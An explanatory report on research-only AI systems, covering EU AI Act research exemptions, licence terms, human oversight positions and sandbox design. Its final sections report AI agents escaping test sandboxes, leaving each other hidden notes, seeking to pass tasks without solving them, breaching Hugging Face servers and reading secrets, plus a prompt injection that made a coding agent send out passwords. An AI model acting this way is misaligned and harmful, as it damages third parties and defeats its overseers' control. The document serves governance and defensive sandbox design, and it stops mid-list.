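# Research-only AI systems: legal status, sandboxes, human oversight, and enforcement after open publication

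## What "research-only" means

A research-only AI system is one that its makers allow people to use only for study, not for real tasks or services. Some of these systems never leave the laboratory that built them, while others are posted on public download sites with a notice. The notice usually sets three conditions. Users may run the system only for research. They must run it in a technical sandbox, a computing environment that limits what a program inside it can read, change and reach. A person must also approve the system's actions before it takes them.

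The conditions matter most for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on a computer, such as running code, editing files, and sending messages, whereas a simple chatbot only returns text. The makers want to rule out autonomous deployment, which means letting a system act on real tasks without a person approving or supervising its actions.

### The three conditions

A research-only limit keeps people from relying on a system that hasn't been tested for their use. Researchers test a system on the questions in their study, which rarely include whether the public can trust it to book travel. Microsoft's *Fara-7B* (2025), a small agent that operates a web browser from screenshots, is a typical case. In the model card, or public documentation page, Microsoft says it did not evaluate the model for every possible use and advises against using it in commercial, high-stakes or regulated settings.

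Under Meta's *Code World Model License* (2025), recipients may use the model only for noncommercial research, including development, education and analysis, as long as the work is "not primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation". The licence has no terms on sandboxes or approvals, so a university group could comply with it while leaving the model running unsupervised overnight on an internet-connected machine.

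A sandbox limits what a program can access, whatever the user's purpose. The need for one is clearest in systems that write their own code. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026) describes The AI Scientist, an agent that generates ideas for machine-learning experiments, programs and runs them, and drafts the paper. In its more open-ended version, a language model writes the code for an experiment and an interpreter immediately runs it for up to an hour, with no step for a person to read it first.

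*AgentBay* (2025) gives the example of software that grades students' programs, where a submission might copy itself until the machine stalls, or try to read a system file that lists user accounts. A sandbox can stop both by blocking dangerous system calls (a program's requests to the operating system), file writes, network connections and new processes. But a useful agent must be allowed to do some of these things. Fara-7B can do very little without the web, so Microsoft recommends lists of permitted or blocked sites as well as a sandbox. Even with these controls, an agent that is allowed to use a shop's website can still buy the wrong thing.

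Human approval covers the actions that the sandbox allows, especially those that are hard to undo. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain why approval is needed in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents are flexible by design, so no one can list all their possible action sequences in advance, and testing before release leaves gaps. Checking only the outputs does not reliably catch errors either. Someone therefore has to judge the actions while the agent runs.

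Microsoft trained *Fara-7B* to stop at "Critical Points" such as a purchase, a booking or an email. The company's announcement defines these as situations that require the user's personal data or consent before a transaction or an irreversible action. The user approves only consequential actions, so this approach depends on the model recognising which actions those are. Requiring a person to approve every action avoids that dependence but takes much more of the person's time.

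### Terms that are easy to confuse

In law, "sandbox" can also mean a regulatory sandbox, which is a legal arrangement for testing a product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. A technical sandbox isolates a system from the outside world, while a regulatory sandbox can let a product reach real customers or patients. A group can have either without the other, since isolating a system does not give legal permission for a trial, and admission to a regulatory sandbox does not isolate the system.

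The terms for human involvement are even less clear. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action, or each consequential one, before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person watches a running system and can step in. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by the person's causal role. A process with a person in the loop produces nothing without that person's contribution, whereas a process with a person on the loop runs by default and the person can redirect or stop it. A computer that acts only if the human approves is therefore in the first category, and one that acts unless the human objects within a limited time is in the second, though the two could have almost identical screens.

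A person over the loop is less closely involved, setting goals and reviewing aggregate results. Baum and Laux do not use that term, and they count periodic review and limits set in advance as forms of being on the loop. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, treat over the loop as a separate position, and the failures in the table's last column follow their account.

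| Position | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | The system waits | Rubber-stamping when many requests arrive |
| On the loop | Watches and steps in | The system carries on | Vigilance decays and alerts tire the watcher |
| Over the loop | Sets goals, reviews aggregate results | The system carries on | Harm to individuals comes to light late |

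One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a self-driving car whose driver must confirm lane changes and may override the choice of route. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but a person can adjust in advance how readily the brakes trigger.

Not everyone uses the terms this way. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses "human-in-the-loop" to mean that the AI drives decisions and people intervene selectively, which is closer to what others call "on the loop". A notice that requires only "a human in the loop" could therefore mean two quite different arrangements, and "a human must approve each action" is clearer wording.

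A mandatory sign-off still does not guarantee oversight, because it counts as a gate however little thought the reviewer gives it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes that a gate passed as routine "supplies no oversight at all". The usual cause is approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who must approve many mostly harmless actions. Darapaneni and colleagues go further and call approval of each action impossible by construction for an agent on a long task. That seems too strong, since software can always make an agent wait. The reviewer's attention is scarcer, and how much of it remains after a day of requests needs to be measured.

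People also say "the system" when they mean quite different things that a group might release:

- The design is the set of ideas behind a system: its architecture, algorithm and training method. A good paper can convey it without any files.
- The code is the program text that puts the design to work, including any approval step or sandbox settings.
- The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run and alter the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whatever the licence terms on use.
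- A hosted demo hands over none of these. The model stays on the makers' server, and visitors send it requests through a web page.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, explains the last difference as one between software as information and software as a tool. Someone with a copy of the weights has both. A demo user has the tool without the information needed to recreate it, so its developers can watch how people use it, refuse some requests and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful.

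Withholding one piece of a published system is a much weaker control. Shevlane describes how Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the final piece of code needed to produce text. Anyone who found a substitute for that code online could use the full model. Gated access, which limits release to people who identify themselves and accept terms, reduces the number of recipients but still gives them copies.

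*Beyond Release* (2025) points out that licence terms can also differ for each piece of a system. Meta separately lists model code, trained weights, training code and demonstration materials among the things its licence covers. A reader who rebuilds a system from the paper alone may never have accepted a licence for any of them.

### Who can enforce a condition

The force of the sentence "a human must approve each action" depends almost entirely on whether it appears in a statute, a contract, a university's rules or the last paragraph of a paper.

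Law binds people whether or not they agreed to it, and public authorities enforce it. Under the European Union's AI Act, many duties depend on whether a system or model is placed on the market or a system is put into service. Placing on the market means first making a system or model available in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer (whoever uses it under their own authority) for first use or for the maker's own use. The intended purpose is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, promotional material and documentation. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to a market surveillance authority, as Darapaneni and colleagues note. According to *Legal Matters in Research Software* (2025), the Act excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific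 research, so it may add few duties for a laboratory that keeps to research.

A use restriction is a licence or contract term that limits what a recipient may do with code or weights. It binds those who accept it, and ordinarily only the other party can enforce it. A person accepts Meta's research licence by clicking a button or by using or distributing the materials. If that person breaks a term, Meta may end the agreement, and the person must then delete the materials and stop using them. Any dispute goes to the courts of California. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares the responses developers reserve for violations, listing termination for Meta's Llama 4, restriction of use for Google's Gemma and for DeepSeek, and warnings or removal for Alibaba's Qwen. In each case the licensor has to act. A bystander harmed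 by a model might have a claim under general law but usually cannot invoke the licence. *Beyond Release* adds that the more a developer customises a licence, the harder it can be to enforce.

An institution's own policy can be stricter than either, but it binds only people who answer to the institution. For the study of The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues wanted to submit machine-written papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They got approval from the University of British Columbia's ethics board and permission from the conference leadership and the workshop's organisers, and they decided beforehand to withdraw every such paper after review. One of the three submissions received an average score of 6.33, above the workshop's usual threshold for acceptance, and the team withdrew it. The rule held because the team still controlled the submission. The ethics board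 has no comparable authority over a stranger who downloads an agent and submits its papers elsewhere.

The remaining kind of notice is a bare request, which nobody can enforce. Fara-7B is again an example. Microsoft released the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software on minimal terms, and the model card lists the acceptable use policy as "N/A". The card recommends a sandbox, human monitoring and no commercial use. Microsoft repeats the advice on sandboxing and monitoring in the public code repository, directly above the installation commands. A company that ignores this advice and runs the model unsupervised in its shop does not breach the licence. Fara-7B is not strictly a research-only system, since Microsoft invites people to build with it "beyond pure research". But many careful-sounding notices take this form, and a reader cannot tell from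 the notice alone whether a contract makes it binding.

### An invented example

Suppose that six university researchers build an agent that proposes and runs laboratory software. It might write a script to clean a batch of measurements, then run it on the group's server. The agent generates about 200 approval requests a day. One person who did nothing else for eight hours would have 2.4 minutes for each request. If all six researchers shared the work equally, each would handle about 33. The group plans to publish a paper, the code and the fine-tuned weights (the weights of an existing model after further training on the group's task). It will include a notice that says "research only, run in a sandbox, a human must approve each action".

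While the agent stays in the laboratory, the researchers can make all three parts of that notice true. They control the server, so they decide which files and networks the agent can reach. They can also require a person to approve every command. The university can shut the project down if they stop doing either of these things. A tired reviewer may still approve a command that deletes the week's data, or a colleague may start using the agent for the department's routine work. That second case would be internal deployment (a developer's use of its own unreleased system for real work inside the organisation), and it would break the research-only condition even if the agent had never been released outside the university.

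After publication, the six researchers can no longer control how others use the system. Readers of the paper may be able to rebuild it, and recipients can delete the approval step from the code or run the weights in another program that never had one. Shevlane also notes that people who share information cannot take it back, and that the first recipient can pass it to others. The planned notice is only a request. Writing it into a licence would give the group a legal claim against recipients who break the terms, if it found out about them, but no technical means of stopping them.

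## Deciding whether the legal research exemption applies, and when it ends

A system labelled "research only" is exempt from the EU's AI Act only if it meets the Act's own tests for research, and it can later stop meeting them without any change to its code. Some of these tests are in the Act's binding articles, and others are in the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that Recital 25, the main recital on research, is non-binding, though courts use recitals to interpret unclear articles.

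A group can work through the tests as four questions:

1. Is the group still building and testing the system, or has someone started to use it? (Article 2(8))
2. If someone is using it, did its makers build it only for scientific research, and do they use it only for that? (Article 2(6))
3. Does it contain a general-purpose model, which has separate rules? (Article 3(63) and Recitals 97 and 109)
4. Does the research involve a practice that the Act prohibits? (Article 5)

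### Before first use

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service, whatever the purpose of the work. Recital 25 extends this exemption to product-oriented research, so it covers a company developing a commercial chatbot as fully as a university physics department. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which has its own rules.

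It is less clear how much of the development process the article covers. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, divides development into early experiments and planning, pre-training, and post-training (later adjustments that make a trained model more useful). He thinks the exemption might cover all three stages or only some. A short summary of the memorandum, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), puts all three outside the Act. This reading seems better, since the article refers to "any" research, testing or development activity.

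This exemption ends at first use, even if the user is not a customer, because the maker's own use can count as putting a system into service. For example, a group that finishes testing its agent and starts relying on it for real work may have put it into service.

### Why "sole purpose" is narrow

A system in use needs a different exemption, Article 2(6), which covers any system or model, along with its output, that its makers "developed and put into service for the sole purpose of" scientific research. The word "and" means that the makers must have built the system for scientific research and must also use it for nothing else.

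A commercial image classifier fails the first condition even if a university uses it only to count cells, because the seller built it for a wider market. A classifier that a laboratory builds for a study and then lends to a clinic for routine diagnosis fails the second. Under Recital 25 (full text in the AI Act Explorer, an online edition of the Act), a system that researchers might use remains subject to the Act unless its makers built it and put it into service solely for research.

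Wernick and Meding (2025), in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, conclude that the exemption covers little more than research inside one institution and direct use by a research collaborator. Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market, so lawyers disagree about whether uploading code or weights ends the exemption. Wernick and Meding add that researchers who work with companies often can't tell when a joint project has become product development.

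Those partnerships are common, and Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis (2026) point out in *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* that public funders sometimes require them as a condition of a grant. They also ask whether a model built exclusively for research loses its exemption retroactively if someone later sees commercial value in it, or whether nobody can ever use it outside research.

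Under Recital 25, the Act applies when someone places a system on the market or puts it into service as a result of research. This suggests that duties begin at that point, and nothing in the recital makes the earlier research unlawful. However, no court has settled the question.

### What counts as scientific research

The Act does not define scientific research. Wyber (2026) observes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, rather than for the Act.

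Pistillo looks for a definition in the EU's REACH regulation, which governs the registration and use of chemicals. REACH also separates scientific research from product-oriented research, and exempts scientific research from some duties. It defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research aims to develop a product or improve a process, and can run up to full-scale production.

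This comparison is fairly easy to apply to AI at the extremes. Pistillo counts "model organisms" as scientific, meaning models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so that they can study it. He also includes models trained for research on how neural networks compute their answers, and a model that Google DeepMind built with the Howard Hughes Medical Institute to simulate how a fruit fly walks and flies. His product-oriented examples are training methods that fix weaknesses in a company's current systems, and efforts to get more out of its processors.

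Neither criterion works well for borderline cases. As Pistillo acknowledges, scale would exclude projects like the Large Hadron Collider, which is plainly science. Purpose is hard to determine when a finding becomes useful later. He gives the example of an AI system that devises and tests a new way of learning, which its developer then adopts for the next generation of models. The research may have been scientific when it started, but it ended up in a product.

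Data protection law offers a second comparison. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) sets out six factors that the European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the GDPR, uses to recognise genuine research:

- a systematic method, with a research plan
- adherence to the ethical standards of the field
- verifiable results that others can scrutinise
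- researchers who can make scientific choices independently
- an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- a potential contribution to science, or a new application of it

A project that meets all six factors is presumably research, and one that misses a factor needs further justification. These factors are easier to apply to a university laboratory than a limit in tonnes is. They are also less strict than the AI Act, because the Board accepts that researchers may also pursue commercial interests. A company laboratory could therefore meet the Board's factors but fail the Act's "sole purpose" test.

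Researchers and companies have asked the European Commission to clear this up. In its proposal to amend the AI Act, the Commission promised to work "with priority" on guidance for Articles 2(6) and 2(8), including how they apply to medicines and medical devices. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* repeats the promise, but its list of guidelines planned for 2026 does not include the research exemptions.

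As of early October 2026, the Commission does not seem to have issued that guidance. The July 2026 amendments did not clarify the exemption either, since Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended Act, shows Article 2(6) with its original wording. Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge* describes joint guidance on AI in medical devices that discusses the research exemption for clinical studies, but that guidance is of little use to groups outside medicine.

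Until the Commission acts, a group has to reach its own conclusion and keep the evidence for it. A dated research plan and a record of who has used the system, and for what, would help. Without such a record, the group would find it hard to prove later that research was the sole purpose.

### When conduct contradicts the label

A provider's documents carry legal weight because they determine the system's intended purpose, but writing "research only" throughout them may not be enough for the exemption to apply.

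The European Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems in May 2026. High-risk systems are those used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, exam marking or credit scoring, along with certain safety components and regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk category with a disclaimer or a narrow description if people are realistically going to use the system for a high-risk purpose. The draft does not cover the research exemption, but a regulator could easily apply the same reasoning to it.

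The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this problem with diagnostic tests for much longer. Under its labelling rules, a company may supply a test still in the laboratory research phase if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." Some companies sold tests with this label to clinical laboratories, which used them on patients. In 2013 guidance, the FDA said it considers all the circumstances of a sale as well as the label. If a seller's advertising suggests a clinical use, or its staff help a clinical laboratory validate the test for patients, the agency can treat the test as an ordinary diagnostic that lacks the required clearance.

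An AI group could contradict its own label in much the same way. It might post an agent with a research-only notice, then demonstrate it to administrators and help them connect it to the payroll system. The group's position under Article 2(6) would arguably be worse than the test seller's, because the FDA tries to establish what the seller intends, whereas Article 2(6) also depends on what the makers do with the system. Once they use it for routine work, research is no longer its sole purpose, even if everyone involved meant the notice sincerely.

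### General-purpose models

Most research agents contain a language model that can do many other things. The Act calls such a model a general-purpose AI model and gives its providers separate duties. The definition in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are on the market, and Recital 97 repeats this exclusion. Under Recital 109, people who develop or use such models for scientific research need not comply with the providers' duties.

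Recital 109 seems more generous than Article 2(6), because it refers to people who develop *or* use a model for research. Research use alone would then be enough, whatever the model was developed for. Pistillo doubts that anyone can rely on this, since EU courts do not allow a recital to override an article. Wernick and Meding question whether Articles 2(6) and 2(8) cover general-purpose models at all. They note that both provisions refer only to "AI models", and they think general-purpose models have their own exceptions instead.

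For a university group, the more pressing problem is that it probably didn't train the underlying model. A company did, and sold or released it for general use. If the group adds tools, instructions and an approval screen solely for research, the system has a research purpose but still contains a model that doesn't. Pistillo treats whether the exemption covers such a system as an open question, though he notes that Article 2(6) refers to "AI systems *or* AI models", so a system might qualify even if its model doesn't. That reading is more sensible, because if both had to qualify, hardly any academic agent could use the exemption, and it would do very little for the legislators' stated aim of protecting research.

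### Research on prohibited practices

The Act bans some uses of AI regardless of safeguards. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet at random to build facial recognition databases. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, takes effect in December 2026.

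Researchers have good reasons to study the AI systems that Article 5 prohibits, if only to learn how to detect them. Wernick and Meding warn that the research exemptions may not protect this work. Article 5 prohibits *using* these systems as well as selling them or putting them into service, and on their reading Article 2(6) covers only putting a system into service. A psychology laboratory that tested an emotion-recognition system on its own students could then be liable even if it never distributed the software. The maximum fine for breaking these bans is €35 million.

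The text of the Act also supports the opposite view. Article 2(6) states that the whole Regulation, which includes the prohibitions in Article 5, does not apply to an exempt system. Article 2(12), which exempts open-source systems, makes an exception for prohibited practices. Article 2(6) has no such exception, which suggests that the legislators did not want one there.

The text seems to better support the view that a genuine research system is also exempt from Article 5. But this argument is untested, and a group that relies on it risks a very large fine. The risk is greater if the study involves real students or employees, because it may then count as testing in real-world conditions. A group relying on this argument should get legal advice before it starts the study.

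### What the exemption removes

The research exemption removes the Act's safety duties as well as its paperwork. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it (Article 14). A laboratory that builds an exempt system to sort patients by urgency has none of these duties under the Act, although a hospital supplier with a nearly identical product would have all of them.

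Under Recital 25, researchers on exempt projects should still follow recognised ethical and professional standards and any other EU law that applies. For example, the GDPR still protects personal data in these projects. The recital does not identify the ethical standards or assign any authority to enforce them, so in practice they have to come from ethics boards, funders and universities.

Each of these has limits. Ethics boards mostly review studies that involve people, so they may never review an agent that only moves files around a server. A funder can make human approval a condition of a grant, but it has little leverage once it has paid out all the money. A university can write rules for all its staff, but it can stop a project that breaks them only if somebody there knows the agent exists.

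The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) contain separate recommendations for researchers, research organisations and funders, and the October 2026 edition acknowledges that AI systems can now plan and carry out complex tasks with some autonomy. The guidelines are a reasonable starting point for a university policy, but a policy for an agent would also need to name the person who approves its actions, the person who can switch it off, and the place where the group keeps its records.

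How much protection the exemption removes depends on the system, because the Act's oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems and many research tools would never be in that category. Pinsent Masons report that EFPIA, the European pharmaceutical industry's association, believes most uses of AI in medicines research would fall outside the high-risk rules even if neither exemption applied. EFPIA's members benefit from that conclusion, but it is plausible for software that screens molecules.

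Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the high-risk rules will not apply to sensitive uses such as recruitment until 2 December 2027, or to AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, even a commercial provider of a high-risk system has no duty under those rules to arrange human oversight, so the patient-sorting laboratory and its commercial rival are in much the same position.

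### When the makers start using the system themselves

Internal deployment is probably the most common way for a system to lose its research status. It requires no release or contract, and it often happens without a deliberate decision, when someone finds a research prototype useful and starts relying on it. Large companies also deploy systems internally on purpose. Pistillo cites GPT-4, which OpenAI's staff could use for about six months before the public could.

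The Act never mentions internal deployment by name, and Pistillo calls its application there an open question. His memorandum offers four ways to bring it within the Act:

- **The maker puts the system into service.** The definition in Article 3(11) includes supply "for own use in the Union".
- **The maker places it on the market.** This requires a commercial activity, which elsewhere in EU product law can include use in a firm's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also count some models used for internal processes as being on the market.
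- **The staff are deployers.** The Act applies to deployers in the Union, and a company or its staff could count as deployers of the company's own system.
- **The output reaches the Union.** A company could run a system in California and send the results to its engineers in Paris, who then use them.

The first argument is the strongest because it relies on words in the definition itself. Wernick and Meding, writing about universities rather than AI companies, also conclude that "putting into service" covers systems developed for in-house use. The second argument is weaker because few people would describe a program that never leaves the office as being "on the market", and Pistillo admits that this reading would erase most of the difference between the two terms.

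The third argument applies to staff in the Union wherever the system was built, but it may lead to lighter duties. A deployer of a high-risk system must inform the people affected and assign competent overseers. The provider must do much more before the system goes into use.

Pistillo then considers three objections. The first is that the Act covers general-purpose models only once they are on the market, so a company that uses its best model only internally has nothing to comply with. He replies that companies rarely use a model on its own, but build it into a system with tools and permissions. Under Recital 97, a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. He adds that otherwise the Act would perversely apply to weaker systems inside a company and leave out the most capable ones.

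One of Pistillo's own footnotes reveals a weakness in this reply. Recital 97 goes on to exempt a developer's own model from the duties for models when the developer uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that an internal coding assistant qualifies, although this is harder to argue if the assistant writes code for the company's products. This exemption applies only to the duties for models, so the system around the model could still be covered.

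The second objection is that an internal system might still count as in development under Article 2(8) for as long as the public can't use it. Pistillo answers that Article 2(8) protects work done *before* a system goes into service, and internal use is already service. That seems right, though it can be hard to tell when testing ends and service begins. A programmer who tries out a new coding agent on a real bug is testing it, but by the time the whole team depends on it six months later, it is in service.

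The third objection is based on the research exemption in Article 2(6), which Pistillo accepts covers some internal systems. He concludes that internal use triggers the Act unless the makers built the system, and use it, solely for scientific research. On this reading, the Act would not cover a model that a laboratory trains only to study deception, but it would cover a model that helps a company train its next commercial product. His memorandum is a preprint that had not yet been reviewed, and no authority has adopted its conclusion. University researchers would still be prudent to assume that he is right, since Wernick and Meding's argument leads to the same conclusion.

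California regulates internal use more directly. Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, explicitly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their own models, as both Pistillo and Apollo Research note. These developers must also send summaries of the assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law applies only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenues above $500 million, so it is unlikely to cover any university laboratory.

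### The laboratory agent, question by question

The six researchers in the invented example have built an agent that writes and runs laboratory software. While they are fine-tuning the model and testing the agent on copies of old measurements, nobody is using it for real work. Article 2(8) therefore applies, and the group doesn't have to show that its purpose is scientific.

In the spring the group starts using the agent on new measurements for a study it plans to publish. That is arguably own use, so Article 2(8) no longer applies and the group must rely on Article 2(6). It built the agent for research and uses it for nothing else. It has a written research plan, no commercial partner, and results that other laboratories can check. The weak point is that a company released the underlying model for general use, so the group has to argue that the system can qualify even though the model does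 not. The agent involves no prohibited practice, and on balance it is probably exempt.

In a variation on this example, the department's administrator sees the agent clean up a spreadsheet in ten seconds and asks to borrow the agent. By the autumn, it is updating the equipment inventory and drafting the timetable for the teaching laboratories. Its code is the same, and it has never left the university's server.

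Research is no longer the agent's sole purpose, so Article 2(6) probably stopped applying when the inventory work began. The group might argue that its documentation still describes a research tool, and that the administrator's use is therefore not the "intended purpose" and doesn't count as putting the agent into service. That argument is weak because the researchers know about the inventory work and help with it, and similar conduct led the FDA to disregard its own research label. The university is also using an AI system under its own authority, which makes it a deployer even if the group wins the argument about intended purpose.

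What the university must do next depends on the task:

| Task given to the agent | Research exemption | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Clean measurements for the group's study | Probably applies | Outside the Act |
| Update the equipment inventory | Lost | Covered, but probably not high-risk |
| Rank applicants for a technician's post | Lost | High-risk, with full duties from 2 December 2027 |
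| Infer staff moods from office webcams | Lost | Prohibited since February 2025 |

The university could easily end up in the third row by accident, because a request to "sort these applications" sounds like another spreadsheet job. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives CV-sifting as an example of how an organisation becomes a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose. Once the rules apply, the university would need to assess and declare the agent's conformity, affix a CE mark (the EU's sign that a product meets its rules) and register the system in an EU database, all before first use. It would also need technical documentation, which is harder to assemble after development has finished and could be impossible for six researchers who kept few notes.

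In the second row, which is less dramatic but probably more typical, the change in legal status does little for safety. The Act now covers the agent, but the inventory work isn't high-risk, so Article 14 still doesn't require a person to approve anything. If the department's tasks add 100 requests a day to the existing 200, each researcher has to judge 50 instead of about 33. The extra requests concern equipment codes and room bookings that none of the researchers knows much about.

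The group could keep its legal position simple by refusing the administrator's request. If the university wants the service, it could use a separate version of the agent with its own documentation and approvers, which would give the researchers a better claim that the original is still only for research. After a term of mixed use, ending the inventory work would make research the agent's only current purpose again, but Article 2(6) does not specify whether a system that has lost the exemption can regain it.

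## Building a sandbox and checking that it is closed

A group that keeps its agent in the laboratory relies heavily on a technical sandbox, because the sandbox limits the agent even when nobody is watching. In 2026, several well-funded AI companies found that their sandboxes were not closed, as they had thought. During tests, their agents reached the internet and broke into other organisations' computers.

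Part of the difficulty is that people use "sandboxed" for anything from a read-only folder to a separate virtual computer. georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, published in March 2026, replaces the word with scores on seven layers. One developer wrote it and it is still awaiting community review. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* adds that nearly all of its product scores come from documentation rather than hands-on tests. Its scale for the strength of a limit is still very useful:

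- **0:** There is no limit.
- **1:** The program can ignore the limit, such as a setting that asks it to send its traffic through a filter.
- **2:** Separate software enforces the limit. The program cannot bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- **3:** The kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it is in place.
- **4:** The resource does not exist inside the sandbox. A machine with no network device has no connection to misuse.

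A prompt that tells an agent to stay off the internet scores 1 at most, because it may well influence the agent but doesn't block its access.

### The seven layers

| Layer | A limit the program could ignore | A limit it cannot change | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | A separate folder on the same machine | A virtual machine with its own kernel | Slower starts, harder debugging |
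| Resources | A request to finish within an hour | Caps on memory, disk and time, set from outside | Long tasks stop unfinished |
| Files | An instruction to leave the raw data alone | Only a copy of the data inside | Copying, and checking what comes out |
| Network | A filter that the program may skip | No network device | No downloads or web tasks |
| Credentials | A password file with a warning in it | Passwords kept outside, where another program uses them | More software to build and secure |
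| Permitted actions | A prompt that forbids deletion | An outside gate that refuses the request | False alarms, interrupted runs |
| Logs | A diary that the program writes itself | A record on another machine | Storage, and someone's time to read it |

**Compute.** A container starts quickly but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can expose the whole machine. A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* explains this design for Docker's own product, and tianpan.co (2026) calls microVMs the current standard for running code written by language models. Programs compiled to WebAssembly launch in under a millisecond and have no access to files or the network by default. However, Python needs a special build to run in WebAssembly, and that build loads slowly.

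Stronger isolation also makes the agent harder to watch. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes how running the desktop agent Cowork inside a virtual machine prevented customers' security software from seeing what the agent was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Limits on memory and disk mostly prevent crashes, but a time limit also makes an escape less likely. OpenAI found in its technical report on the July incident that the longer a model could work on a task, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox. But a short limit can hide capabilities that the researchers may want to measure.

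**Files.** Cowork's users can share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without deletion. The six researchers in the invented example, whose agent cleans laboratory measurements, can more simply give it a copy and keep the originals elsewhere, so that a mistaken deletion affects only the copy. They still have to inspect any script the agent writes before they run it outside the sandbox, where the script would have their permissions.

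**Network.** Many groups use an allowlist, a list of permitted destinations. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a grant of capabilities, because the agent can use every function that a permitted site offers. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers to work. An outside report showed that a malicious file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the filter let the traffic through because the address was on the allowlist.

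Removing the network can cause a different problem by making some tasks impossible. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible spreadsheet task, which depended on online documents the agent could not open. The agent spent a long time looking for a solution and tried to break through one of the few services it could reach. A group that cuts off the network should therefore also remove the tasks that need it.

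**Credentials.** E2B, a commercial sandbox, scores 4 for compute isolation but only 1 for credentials, because the agent can read any password stored inside. In a February 2026 Anthropic exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code, the company's coding agent, a prompt that included instructions to send cloud passwords to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the request came from the user, there was little to trigger the model's own safeguards. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file and network access would have prevented this.

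A sandbox's other layers can permit actions that still need stopping, such as deleting a shared dataset. A person can approve such actions individually, or software can screen them. Anthropic reports that its automatic screening catches roughly 83% of Claude Code's overeager actions before they happen. Because it misses some, screening works best on top of harder limits.

The taxonomy scores logs on whether they exist and how hard they are to tamper with. TechRadar points out that the score does not measure how quickly a warning reaches a person, so a system with excellent logs could take days to raise an alarm.

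None of the products in the taxonomy covers all seven layers well, so the taxonomy suggests combining them and taking the higher score at each layer. That seems optimistic, because each extra product gives an agent more software to attack, and a badly written filter can open a route that the bare virtual machine didn't have. In Anthropic's own products, the established isolation tools held up, but the filter the company wrote itself failed.

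### How sandboxes failed in 2026

The most serious incident began in July, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but OpenAI had deliberately given them a shared internal server that supplied software packages and could reach the internet. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the server and got out through it.

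The agents also used the server to leave notes for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were involved, each in its own sandbox. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

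The agents were looking for ways to pass their tasks without solving them, and the search led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

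OpenAI had several chances to prevent this:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
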